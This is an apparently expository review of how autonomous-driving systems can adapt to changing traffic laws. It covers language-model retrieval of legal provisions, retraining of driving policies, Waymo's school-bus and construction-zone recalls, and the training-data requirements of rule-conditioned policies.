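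Judging legal duties separately from advice is useful when a city changes its law, because a driver's manual mixes the two. It can also leave the car with no acceptable action if every candidate breaks a rule or a guideline, and the car then needs another way to decide.

Cai and colleagues tested the system on 30 scenarios described in text, which gave 76 scenario-manoeuvre pairs. GPT-4o judged 82 per cent of the pairs correctly without the retrieved law and all of them with it. Its errors without the law included rejecting a left turn on red from one one-way street into another, which Massachusetts allows, and accepting overtaking at a junction, which Boston forbids. It judged the zipper merge correctly even without the law, presumably because that norm was in its training data.

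The perfect score may overstate how well the search works, because the team found the scenarios by reading Boston's rules and driving manual, the same documents the system searched. The scenario descriptions may therefore contain exactly the details needed for the search. GPT-4o was right in 32 of 35 recorded street scenes, where it had to find those details in images.

Cai and colleagues also replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, and the system correctly rejected a right turn on red that would have been legal in Boston. Swapping the documents is the simplest way to change the traffic rules, but this example is easier than it looks. Traffic in Singapore keeps left, so a right turn crosses the path of oncoming cars, and the equivalent of Boston's right on red is a left turn.

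A later version has a much broader test set. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Driving with Regulation*, assembled 500 scenarios from Boston, Singapore and Los Angeles, 360 of them written and 140 from recorded drives, and linked them to 562 rules. Sixty of the written scenarios are hard cases that involve unusual local rules or at least three rules at once, such as a school bus at a junction with broken traffic lights. The table shows the share of correct judgements on written scenarios:

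| Scenarios | Compliance with the law | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 98% | 98% |
| Hard | 99% | 94% |

In the hard cases, compliance accuracy rose from 86 per cent, so the legal text matters most for rules that were poorly covered in a general-purpose model's training. For example, such models often fail to apply Boston's requirement to stay in the right lane except when passing or preparing to turn left.

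All these scores measure judgements about single moments, not how well the system copes when its own decisions change the next scene. The 2024 road trial did not test this either, because a human drove while the system ran alongside on a university campus in Los Angeles. The system took 2 seconds to answer with a full explanation and 0.67 seconds with only rule numbers. The team considers this fast enough for choosing manoeuvres but leaves steering and braking to other software.

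### Finding the provisions that apply

Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, give the most detailed measurements of what goes wrong in turning legal text into instructions for a car. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each covering one type of situation. They arranged the features of traffic scenes in a tree of 227 tags, where "T-intersection", for example, is under "intersection", which is under "road". People marked which tags each provision involves.

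The team then tested how well a language model with 8 billion weights, Qwen3-8B, could reproduce these marks. For every provision and every tag, it had to answer yes or no to whether the provision describes a situation that includes the tag. Recall is the share of the correct tags that the model found, and precision is the share of its chosen tags that were correct. F1 combines them in one number that is high only if both are high:

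| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone (zero-shot) | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Model fine-tuned on marked provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
| Ordinary retrieval from a reference document | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Graph-based retrieval | 0.866 | 0.037 | 0.070 |
| Written definition for each tag | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Learned prompt for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

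The model alone found nearly all the right tags, but about four in five of the tags it chose were wrong. Jian and colleagues think the model followed associations from everyday life. If a provision merely mentioned traffic lights, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk", because lights usually stand near them.

Such errors can give a car rules that do not apply. Suppose a provision covers the lights that open and close lanes in a tunnel, and the model has also tagged it "crosswalk". If the car looks up every provision that shares a tag with the scene, it will retrieve the tunnel rule at each crosswalk. With many such provisions, the car would slow down, stop or avoid changing lanes for no legal reason. It could also retrieve conflicting rules, leaving a planner with hard constraints no lawful plan.

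The same error has the opposite effect in Jian and colleagues' lookup, which retrieves a provision only if the scene has all of the provision's tags (K ⊆ Q, where K is the set of the provision's tags and Q is the set of the scene's). An extra "crosswalk" tag makes the car miss a rule that applies in a tunnel without a crosswalk. If a work-zone limit on freeways is missing the tag "work zone", the car will apply it on every freeway. The tags therefore need both high recall and high precision, whichever way the car looks up the law.

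The best method keeps the language model's weights fixed and learns a short prompt for each tag. Each prompt is 20 lists of numbers that the model takes as input along with the question. A single learned prompt shared by all the tags reached an F1 of only 0.260, while ordinary written definitions, one for each tag, reached 0.764. So most of the improvement comes from explaining each tag separately, which an engineer could do by writing definitions, without training anything.

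None of the test provisions appeared in the data used to learn the prompts, so the result is a fair indication of how the method would handle a newly passed law that refers to familiar road features. A law about something outside the 227 tags would need a new tag, marked examples and a new prompt, but the driving policy could stay the same.

### From a provision to a requirement

Once the right provision is found, the car still needs to know what it requires. Jian and colleagues also had the model extract what a driver must and must not do, using words such as "should" and "not allowed" as clues. They took 5,897 recorded Chinese traffic scenarios, which contain 896 distinct combinations of tags, and compared the model's lists of requirements with lists that people had prepared.

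The full method scored 0.733 for mandatory behaviour and 0.772 for prohibited behaviour. The best alternatives scored 0.364 and 0.390, and the model alone scored 0.234 and 0.152. The full method therefore scored about twice as high as the best alternatives. Jian and colleagues describe these gains as 36.9 and 38.2 per cent, but the figures are differences in percentage points.

They call this measure accuracy, but it is an F1 score for shared words. "Keep at least 50 metres" and "keep at least 100 metres" share four of their five words, so the wrong limit would score 0.8, more than the method's average. A correct requirement in different words could score much lower. The method scored 0.590 and 0.695 on a measure of similarity in meaning, but that measure does not test whether a limit is right either. The scores show that the method finds far more of the relevant content than the alternatives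 do, but not how often a car that followed the output would break the law.

A supplementary test helps explain why the model performed poorly on its own. The model did well on questions from the Chinese driving-licence exam, which are worded much like the law, but it had trouble recognising which rule applied on a particular street.

The team also installed the method as a monitor in 20 automated cars at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads with simulated traffic, in 15 scenarios designed to provoke violations. The monitor recorded more than half of the systems failing to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crosswalks. It also recorded 85 per cent crossing lane markings illegally, including double solid yellow lines.

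Experts confirmed the monitor's findings, which makes this the strongest practical result for rules that a language model has extracted from legal text. The trial showed that the extracted rules can be used to detect violations, but it did not test whether they can prevent them, because none of the cars used the monitor's output to choose a lawful path.

### Translating before the car drives

A language model can interpret the law before a car drives. Jian and colleagues also attached their extracted requirements to more than 1,500 km of roads on OpenStreetMap, a free digital map, in nine regions of the United States and China where robotaxis operate. A car could then read the requirements from its map, as it would read rules an authority had published as data. Engineers would have to run the extraction again when a law changed, but they could check the result before any car used it.

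*Driving, Fast or Slow* (2026) uses language models to write an executable program instead of a list of requirements. One model, the coder, translates the regulation into Resin, a programming language for logic with probabilities, using a fixed set of spatial relations between road users. A second model, the judge, checks the program against the regulation for gaps or misreadings, and a compiler checks that the program is well formed. The coder revises the program until both the judge and the compiler accept it.

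This produces a program that an expert can read and test, which is hard to do with advice that a model writes afresh for each scene. The automatic checks could still miss a misreading of the law. A compiler would accept a speed limit of 300 km/h as readily as one of 30, so only the judge could catch that error, and it may misread the sentence in the same way as the coder. Manas and colleagues note that language-model systems are not yet suited to formal verification. Having a person review each new program would be far quicker than having them write it from scratch, and would return responsibility for the interpretation to a person.

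A car has to follow some instructions before anyone can review them, such as the cones and signs around roadworks that appeared overnight. For these, *SAGE* (2026) generates a pool of possible paths through the work zone and lets a language model influence only the choice among them. A separate check then tests the selected path. If the path fails, the check looks in the same pool for a similar one that passes. If the model's answer is missing or unusable, the system selects a path from the geometry alone.

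The car therefore always has a path, and a misreading by the model cannot produce one outside the pool. But the fallback can be least reliable when the temporary rule matters most, because the geometry of the approach may suggest driving straight on where the cones send traffic into another lane.

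## Updating the model instead, and what deployed fleets have done

The methods described so far keep the driving policy's weights fixed when the law changes. Developers can instead train the policy further under the new rule and install the new weights in every car. Liu and colleagues rejected this in 2022 as too expensive to repeat for each version of the law, but Gigaflow's low training cost weakens that objection.

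### The case for retraining

A car with a rule monitor depends on a driving policy, a formula and a backup policy. Engineers have to test all three, as well as the handovers between the two policies, which can fail because the backup policy may find no lawful path. A retrained policy runs without a monitor or backup, so engineers have only one system to validate.

The policy also learns the new rule together with the rest of its driving. If the rule is to let cars merge in turn before the bridge, a policy that practises merging in simulation can learn to keep the gap open, slow down early and predict whether the other driver will move in. A monitor can reject a plan that closes the gap, but it can't teach the policy these skills. In principle, this training works even for new kinds of rules, as long as the simulator can represent them and the reward can score them.

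Simulation also avoids the wait for recordings of people driving under a new law, because a simulator can apply the law before it takes effect.

### From Boston to Singapore without local recordings

Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested how far simulation can replace local driving data. Their method, NOMAD, starts from a policy that has learned by imitation from 3,200 recorded scenes in Boston. It then adapts the policy to Singapore:

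1. A program takes pieces of Singapore's lane map and places vehicles on them, each with a starting speed and a goal further along the road. This produces 25,600 scenes.
2. The policy drives all the moving vehicles in a scene. A vehicle earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
3. Training adjusts the weights to increase the return, minus a penalty for departing from the Boston policy.

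The penalty is 0.08 times the average of a quantity D, which for any one situation is

D = Σ π₀(a) · log(π₀(a) / π(a))

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the Boston policy assigns to action a, π(a) is the probability under the new policy, and the sum runs over all actions. D is zero when the two policies agree, and large when the new policy assigns a very low probability to an action that was likely under the Boston policy. The penalty preserves the human style of driving, which such a simple reward would not teach.

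In closed-loop tests on recorded Singapore scenes, each vehicle had nine seconds to reach its goal. Realism measures how closely its speed, its distance from others and its position on the road resemble those of human drivers there:

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Boston policy, unchanged | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
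| Replay of the human drivers | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD has a range of scores because the team kept several versions of the policy from the training run, and a developer can choose among them. The human replay scores below 100 per cent, presumably because it rounds the drivers' movements to the policy's fixed set of actions. The adaptation ran for a billion simulated steps, which took 72 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor.

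Most of the gain came from staying on the road. The Boston policy failed by leaving the road in 36.0 per cent of attempts, against 0.9 per cent for NOMAD. Failures that involved a collision fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. The same amount of extra practice on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore, so much of the gain depended on using the local map.

The only traffic rule that clearly changed was which side of the road to drive on, and the policy learned it from the map. Vehicles start in lanes that run in the local direction and have goals further along them, so keeping left is the easiest way to arrive without a head-on collision. The reward has no term for red lights, priority or speeding, so a ban on a turn at red lights in Singapore would not have changed the simulation or the trained policy.

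Speed limits affected only the vehicles' starting speeds. The map contained no posted limits, so Wang and colleagues instead used the highest starting speed recorded on each stretch of road. They also estimated traffic density from recordings, although they note that traffic sensors could supply it. All the Singapore scenes came from a single district.

NOMAD is good evidence that simulation can fit a policy to new roads, but it provides little evidence about adapting one to a change in the law. To use NOMAD for that, a developer would have to add the new rule to the reward, and the penalty would then discourage the policy from following the rule. If the Boston policy usually turned right on red, D would be large every time the new policy waited.

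### Putting the law into the reward

An earlier project did train on a traffic rule and its exception. German law forbids crossing a solid line but permits it when an obstacle blocks the lane. In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (2024), Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues penalised an agent for colliding, leaving its lane or leaving the road. When the lane ahead was blocked, they cut the penalties for leaving the lane or the road to a tenth. They ranked the rules by priority, following the rulebooks of Censi and colleagues, but used the ranking to shape training instead of to guide a planner.

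The agent first practised ordinary driving in CARLA and then trained on scenes with a blocked lane. Agents that controlled acceleration and turning directly could not learn the task, with or without the reduced penalties. An agent that chose whole paths learned it, and performed better with the reduced penalties. It still sometimes failed, mostly because it returned to its lane too early.

During training, the simulator supplied exact information about when the exception applied. Afterwards the agent drove from an overhead image alone, with the rule and the exception stored in its weights. If lawmakers narrowed the exception, Bogdoll and colleagues would have to change the reward and retrain the agent.

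Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, applied the same idea to a much larger type of network. A vision-language-action model takes in images and text and produces control commands, in this case throttle and steering. The team first trained it to imitate a hand-written driving program, using about 20,000 images from CARLA. They then fine-tuned it on the three UK Highway Code checks they had built with PyReason:

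- **Rule H, the hierarchy of road users.** The car must start to slow down when a pedestrian or cyclist has priority at a junction or crossing.
- **Rule 125, safe speed.** The car must stay below the lowest of four thresholds, which depend on the road layout, other road users, the weather and visibility.
- **Rule 126, following distance.** The gap must be at least the normal stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, the road and the vehicle.

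For each image, the model proposed four actions. A program calculated where each would take the car a moment later and checked the result against the rules. Training then raised the probability of the actions that scored above the average of the four. All of this ran on a single consumer graphics card.

The table shows how often the model broke each rule when it applied, using the best of three training algorithms. The test figures follow from the published scores, which average +1 for compliance and −1 for a violation:

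| Rule | During fine-tuning | Test images, before | Test images, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | From nearly 100% to almost 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 125 | From 2–3% to below 0.1% | 4% | 0% |
| 126 | Between 8% and 16%, with no clear trend | 12.7% | 10.1% |

Dagda and colleagues attribute the poor result for Rule 126 to the required gap, which keeps changing with the speed of the vehicle in front, the traffic lights and the state of the road. The model therefore has to adjust constantly instead of reacting once.

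The scoring may add to the difficulty. A car that is already too close can't restore the gap instantly. Braking at 3 m/s² for half a second, for example, shortens the distance travelled by less than 40 centimetres. All four proposed actions then break the rule and get the same score for it, so the policy can't learn from that score which is best.

The perfect result for Rule H doesn't show that the car gives way, because the check only requires it to begin slowing down. The tests were also open-loop.

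The result for icy roads is more encouraging. Fine-tuning raised the model's compliance with the speed rule there from 43.6 per cent to 100 per cent. The team attributes the low initial figure to demonstrations that broke the rule. Recordings made under an old law likewise show driving that breaks the current one, so fine-tuning with a reward might correct for those too. However, none of the three rules changed during the experiment, and the reward also penalised departures from the demonstrations.

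In a further experiment, the team left one rule at a time out of the reward. Violations of Rule H rose from 0 to 6.1 per cent when Rule H was left out, but they also rose to 5.4 per cent without Rule 125 and 4.4 per cent without Rule 126. (These rates are not comparable with the table, since violations of Rule 126 were 5.9 per cent in this experiment.) The team concludes that each rule mainly teaches its own behaviour, but these figures suggest otherwise for Rule H. Engineers who retrain a model for one new rule would also need to retest the old ones.

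### Tesla in China, and data for a new country

Cars on public roads provide a harder test. The cases below concern cars that entered a country with different rules or followed existing rules badly, but none involves a law that changed while the cars were in service. A company's cars may use a learned policy, hand-written rules or both, and their behaviour on the road doesn't reveal which. A "software update" may or may not have changed any weights.

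Jian and colleagues mention repeated traffic violations during Tesla's trial of its driver-assistance system in China, including breaches of lane-use rules and traffic signals. The drivers risked penalty points and licence suspension. The team cites March 2025 headlines reporting that the free trial was halted a week after it began, while Tesla sought regulatory approval.

The account doesn't include the number of violations or the distance driven. The system might have missed a signal, misread a lane marking or never learned the local rule, and the account doesn't have enough detail to tell which.

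Companies have sought local driving data when entering a new country. Wang and colleagues cite a news report that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, would start collecting data in Tokyo in 2025 with human drivers at the wheel. They also cite the British developer Wayve on its tour of 500 cities, and say its model could drive without local data in cities similar to those in its training but needed recordings from places with distinctly different traffic. They don't report how much data either company needed, or how much of it was used to teach local law rather than local roads and habits.

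### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that displays its stop signals, and to remain stopped. Waymo's cars often stopped but did not stay stopped. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus could drive on before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. In temporal logic, the cars met the requirement to stop but violated the "until" condition that sets how long they must remain stopped.

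Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the school bus case that first drew attention occurred in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo released new software on 5 November, and all 3,067 affected cars had it by 17 November, according to a copy of the recall record, *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in such situations.

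The school district in Austin, Texas, recorded five more violations after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about the updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new software, but that cannot explain the violations in January. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations in total, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

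One of the January incidents had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming bus. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. Retraining the driving policy would not have corrected the assistant's answer, though a policy that recognised the signals with more certainty might have made the question unnecessary.

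In November 2026, the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the update was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

Violations therefore continued after the update. It is unclear whether they became less frequent, because these accounts don't give the number of stopped buses the cars encountered before and after it. A car can also break the rule without anyone recording it, so a lack of citations doesn't show that there were no violations. The law had not changed, so this was an old rule that the cars still did not follow reliably.

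### Closed lanes on the freeway

Roadworks are closer to a changing rule because, although the duty to stay out of a closed lane is old, each closure applies at a new place and for a limited time. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 after several failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in Arizona and California. According to NHTSA, the software could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

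Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May. It resumed them in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing the traffic.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway rides in all its markets. Waymo said the construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). State officials said the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May. They did not say whether the cars had missed the signs and cones or had detected them and responded wrongly.

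### A rule that lasts a fortnight

Suppose a city closes one lane of a street for 14 days. A training run as long as NOMAD's would take three days on one processor, and less on several. If installation then took 12 days, as it did for the school-bus update, the last cars would receive the new weights on day 15, after the lane had reopened.

This estimate leaves no time for testing. It may also overstate the installation time, since Waymo's dates don't show how fast the company could have worked in an emergency, and a city that announces the closure early gives developers a head start. The school-bus fix took longer to prepare. Waymo released it 44 days after the Atlanta incident.

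The amount of testing depends on how rare violations have to be. If the cars pass 3,000 independent test encounters without a violation, engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A simulator can run that many encounters quickly, but the result is only as reliable as the simulation. Engineers also need to test the old rules separately.

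Timing is also a problem because, as Jian and colleagues stress, changes in the law take effect on specific dates. During a 12-day installation, some cars would follow the new rule too early or others would follow the old one too late. A developer could avoid this by storing both sets of weights in every car and switching to the new set on the day the law changes. Jian and colleagues also cite a 2025 requirement in China that regulators approve driving-software upgrades, and waiting for approval could take up part of the fortnight too.

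Companies can respond faster by changing where and when the cars drive. Waymo did this after some of its cars drove into standing water on higher-speed roads. While the full remedy was in development, the company updated its maps and tightened its weather restrictions, and all affected cars had these changes by 20 April 2026, according to NHTSA. If a lane were closed for two weeks, a company could likewise send its cars down another street without new training. Passengers might have a longer ride, or no ride if the closure cut off their destination.

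## How much training data each set of rules needs

Liu and colleagues also object to giving a policy the law as an input because it would then need "abundant training data under different laws", and because every extra input makes training harder. They give no figures. The amount of data needed depends mainly on how much of what the policy learns under one set of laws also applies under another.

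### Counting the regimes

A contextual Markov decision process is a family of Markov decision processes that share their states and actions but differ in a fixed setting, the context. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, proposed the model for cases in which the learner cannot see the context, such as the age of a visitor to a website. In *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information* (Modi, Jiang and colleagues, 2017), the learner sees the context before each episode, as a rule-conditioned policy does. With the rule vector θ as the context, each regime has its own process:

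M(θ) = (states, actions, P_θ, R_θ)

P_θ gives the probabilities of the next state, and R_θ gives the reward. A lower speed limit changes R_θ because the same speed now gets a lower reward. If other drivers slow down too, it also changes P_θ, and a simulator that adjusts only the learner's penalties will model those drivers incorrectly.

Suppose θ contains k independent rule parameters, each with m levels that call for noticeably different driving. Any level of one parameter can occur with any level of the others, so there are

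m × m × … × m = mᵏ

regimes. Five parameters with four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024, and ten give more than a million. If every regime were a separate problem, Gigaflow's 9,500 years of simulated driving would leave about nine years per regime with five parameters, but only about 79 hours with ten.

This count is too high for real traffic law, because countries copy much of it from each other. *TrafficSignBench* compared its 34 Russian traffic signs with the signs and markings of six other countries, and found ones with the same meaning for between 84 per cent of the signs (France) and all of them (Turkey).

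A parameter can also have fewer levels than its range suggests. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies by self-play on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with random reward weights as in Gigaflow. Each agent's penalty for hitting the edge of the road had a weight between 0 and 1. Agents with very low weights hit the edge more often, but all those with weights above 0.25 avoided it equally well, so three-quarters of the range amounted to a single level.

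### When similar regimes can share data

Training does not have to include every set of rules if a small change in the rules makes only a small difference. Suppose that moving the rule vector by a distance d changes the reward for any state and action by at most L·d and does not change the transitions. Then the average reward per step of any fixed policy also changes by at most L·d.

If the best policy for one regime is used in another at distance d, it may earn up to L·d less than before. The best policy for the new regime may earn up to L·d more there than in the old one. So the loss from using the wrong regime's policy is at most 2L·d. If a developer can tolerate a loss of e, every regime needs a training regime within a distance of e/(2L).

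Suppose this distance is 5 km/h for a speed limit between 30 and 100 km/h. Training at seven limits (35, 45, 55, ..., 95 km/h) is then enough. Five parameters with seven grid points each require 7⁵ = 16,807 regimes, and halving the tolerated loss multiplies that number by 2⁵ = 32. The number of regimes needed is finite, but it grows exponentially with k.

Many traffic rules do not meet the smoothness assumption. If the penalty for speeding jumps from 0 to 1 at the limit, a car driving at 49 km/h gets no penalty under a limit of 50 and the full penalty under a limit of 48. The best behaviour still changes gradually with the limit, since the car should always drive just below it, but a small error above the limit is a violation. A penalty that grows with the excess speed restores smoothness. Some parameters, such as whether right turns on red are legal, have only two values, so training has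 to include both.

Modi and colleagues turn the grid argument into a bound. Their algorithm pools the data from all contexts within a small distance r of each other and learns one model per group. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes in which its policy falls more than ε short of the best is at most of the order of

(N·H²·S·A / ε³) × (S + ln(NSA/δ) · ln(N/δ))

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode, and N is the number of groups needed to cover all the contexts. N grows roughly as 1/rᵏ, and r has to shrink in proportion to ε. With five parameters (k = 5), halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 2⁵ × 2³ = 256, ignoring logarithms.

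The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a visible context, and known limits on how fast the rewards and transitions change with the context. Driving has continuous states, so the formula gives no usable number of kilometres. Modi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm with this kind of guarantee needs data that grows at least in proportion to N. In that case, knowing the right action in one group doesn't help to find the right action in the next. Traffic regimes are much more alike, since a car should brake for a child in all of them.

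### When rules act separately

If each rule adds its own penalty and the rules do not interact, a learner can study them one at a time. It needs one baseline regime, plus three more for each of the five parameters to cover that parameter's other levels. That makes 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 regimes instead of all 1,024 combinations.

Modi and colleagues analyse a related case in which every context is a weighted mixture of d basic processes and the learner knows the weights. Their bound then grows no faster than about d⁴. Penalty weights like Gigaflow's fit this pattern quite well, since the reward is a weighted sum. A speed limit fits less well, because the penalties under a limit of 40 are not the average of those under 30 and 50.

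The algorithm of Modi and colleagues learns a model of each basic process and uses these models to compute a new policy for every episode. But a driving policy with fixed weights does no such planning, so it must already have learned what to do under each combination of rules.

The best behaviour can depend on the combination of rules even when their penalties are added together. A lower speed limit makes overtaking a tractor take longer, and so does a larger minimum gap before the car pulls back in. Overtaking might still be worthwhile under either change alone but pointless under both. Training on the 16 regimes would never include both changes at once.

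### Interpolation and extrapolation

Suppose a policy was trained with speed limits from 30 to 100 km/h. If an engineer enters 65, the policy has to interpolate, which means responding to a value between those it was trained on. Training has corrected its speed at limits slightly above and below 65, so a network whose output changes smoothly with the limit will drive at about 65 km/h.

If the engineer enters 20, the policy has to extrapolate beyond its training range. One network may have learned to compare its speed with the limit and will slow to 20, while another may have learned a response that flattens out at the low end of the range and will stay at 30. Both could have had the same training return, because no episode penalised driving at 30 under a limit of 20. At 20 the car also meets new situations, such as being overtaken by cyclists, so even a policy that picks the right speed could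 drive badly.

Extrapolation sometimes works. The motorway policy of Wolf and colleagues, whose input was a speed difference, coped with desired speeds well below its training range. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares two ways of giving a simulated robot a limit on its total penalty for unsafe behaviour. A simple imitation policy with the limit as an extra input adapted to some extent within the range of its data. When the limit was set above the highest total penalty in the data, the policy's actual penalty rose sharply in one task and its reward fell in others. The paper's own method stayed safe at such limits. Whether a policy can extrapolate therefore depends on its design, and a developer can find out only by testing it.

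A policy may also have to extrapolate when every number is within the range it trained on, because the combination can be new. For example, a policy trained only on low speed limits with short minimum gaps and high speed limits with long ones has had no training on a low limit with a long gap.

### Learning a limit from three examples

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives an early measurement of how well a policy generalises from a few settings. A constraint-conditioned policy receives a cost limit as input and should earn as much reward as it can without exceeding that limit. The team simulated a ball, a car, a drone and a four-legged robot, which had to move in a circle or along a track. They incurred a cost when they left the safe area and, on the track, also when they went too fast.

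Training used limits of 20, 40 and 60. The tests used 13 limits from 10 to 70, ten of which were new. The table shows by how much the robots exceeded the new limits on average:

| Task | Limit simply added to the input | Method of Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 6.29 | 0.83 |
| Car, circle | 12.74 | 1.49 |
| Drone, circle | 14.97 | 0.47 |
| Drone, track | 9.96 | 0.33 |
| Four-legged robot, track | 7.76 | 3.25 |

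The middle column shows results for a policy trained with the basic rule-conditioned recipe. Its results were about as bad when the average included the three limits used in training, so the policy had not learned to respect those reliably either. Three values were too few for it to learn how to use the limit it was given.

The better method splits its estimate of future reward and cost into a part that depends on the state and action and a part that depends only on the limit, much as successor features do. This lets it estimate reward and cost for limits under which no robot has collected data. It then computes the best permitted actions for many such limits and trains the policy to imitate those actions.

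Yao and colleagues also tested whether more training limits would help a simpler method, which trains a separate policy for each limit and blends the two nearest. With six limits instead of three, the average excess across four tasks fell from 16.72 to 12.49, though it rose in the car task. Their own method averaged 0.69 with three limits. So for a single parameter, the training method mattered much more than doubling the number of limits. The experiment had only one constraint, so it could not show how the need for data grows with several.

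### Equal data for every traffic sign

*TrafficSignBench* covers many more rules. Its simulator tests planners in closed loop on 29 types of scenario, with 800 training scenes and 200 test scenes for each. A planner succeeds if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Planners without access to the signs' rules succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 per cent of cases.

The team then fine-tuned one of them, PlanT-2, on 29,462 trajectories, or about 1,000 per type of scenario, and added the signs to its input. Its overall success rate rose from 5.9 to 72.3 per cent. To check that it was using the signs, they hid the meaning of each sign in a sample of 580 test scenes:

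| Type of sign | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Sample, signs visible | Sample, meaning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 5.8% | 57.2% | 55.5% | 12.6% |
| Speed | 29.8% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 17.5% |
| Obstacles and reserved lanes | 0.7% | 90.8% | 83.8% | 5.6% |
| Routing (turn bans, one-way streets) | 1.1% | 58.4% | 65.6% | 23.4% |

Each sign had nearly the same amount of data, yet the results ranged from 57 to 96 per cent. The problem with routing signs was mostly navigation, as the planner obeyed 98.2 per cent of those in the sample but often failed to complete the legal detour. It complied with priority signs in only 71.4 per cent of cases. Obeying a speed limit requires knowing only one number, while yielding depends on what several other road users are about to do, so a thousand examples cover it less well.

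These results suggest that roughly a thousand demonstrations can be enough to teach a planner a simple sign. However, the benchmark splits training and test scenes by map rather than by rule, so it tests planners on new streets with rules they have already seen. Each scene also has only one target rule, so the benchmark does not test the combinations of rules that make mᵏ so large.

### Why rare rules teach the policy little

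A large dataset can still contain very little about a particular rule. Training maximises the average return over all regimes, and in the form that *Reward-Machine-Guided, Self-Paced Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives for contextual processes, each regime counts in proportion to how often it occurs:

maximise φ(θ₁)·V(θ₁) + φ(θ₂)·V(θ₂) + …

where V(θ) is the policy's expected return under regime θ and φ(θ) is the share of episodes with that regime. A regime that makes up one episode in a thousand has a weight of 0.001, however important it is to the people who live under it.

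Suppose a rule exists only in that regime and comes up in one of every 200 episodes there. One episode in 200,000 then involves the rule, and a million episodes contain about five examples. If the penalty for a violation is 1, a policy that always breaks the rule loses 0.000005 per episode on average. Improving comfort by 0.001 in every episode is worth 200 times as much, so the rule has little effect on the weights during training.

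Some of those five examples may also be useless for training, because the reward helps the policy learn a rule only if some of its likely actions would break that rule. *TrafficSignBench* notes that random scenes rarely test the intended rule, since the crossing traffic may never appear or the car may already be driving at the posted limit. It therefore uses scenes designed to make violations likely. For example, a convoy sets off just as the car reaches the junction, or the shortest route leads down a forbidden street. Its training method also gives extra weight to the moments when a sign matters and limits each family of signs to a quarter of a batch.

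A developer with a simulator can generate more training examples for a rare set of rules by sampling those rules more often. If the developer has only recordings, and they contain just five examples of those rules, the developer can only repeat those five.

### When more experience does not help

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, show that a large volume of training data can achieve little without variety. They trained policies by self-play for up to 100 billion agent steps with a fixed reward. With a simple reward, the policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself. Among cars that followed a standard hand-written traffic model, its collision rate was at least ten times as high and did not improve steadily with further training. A richer reward gave a similar result.

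These policies lacked experience with other kinds of driver. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's reward conditioning with largely solving this problem, but they note that it needs a massive amount of training and that designers still have to work out what distribution to draw the reward weights from, instead of what values to give them.

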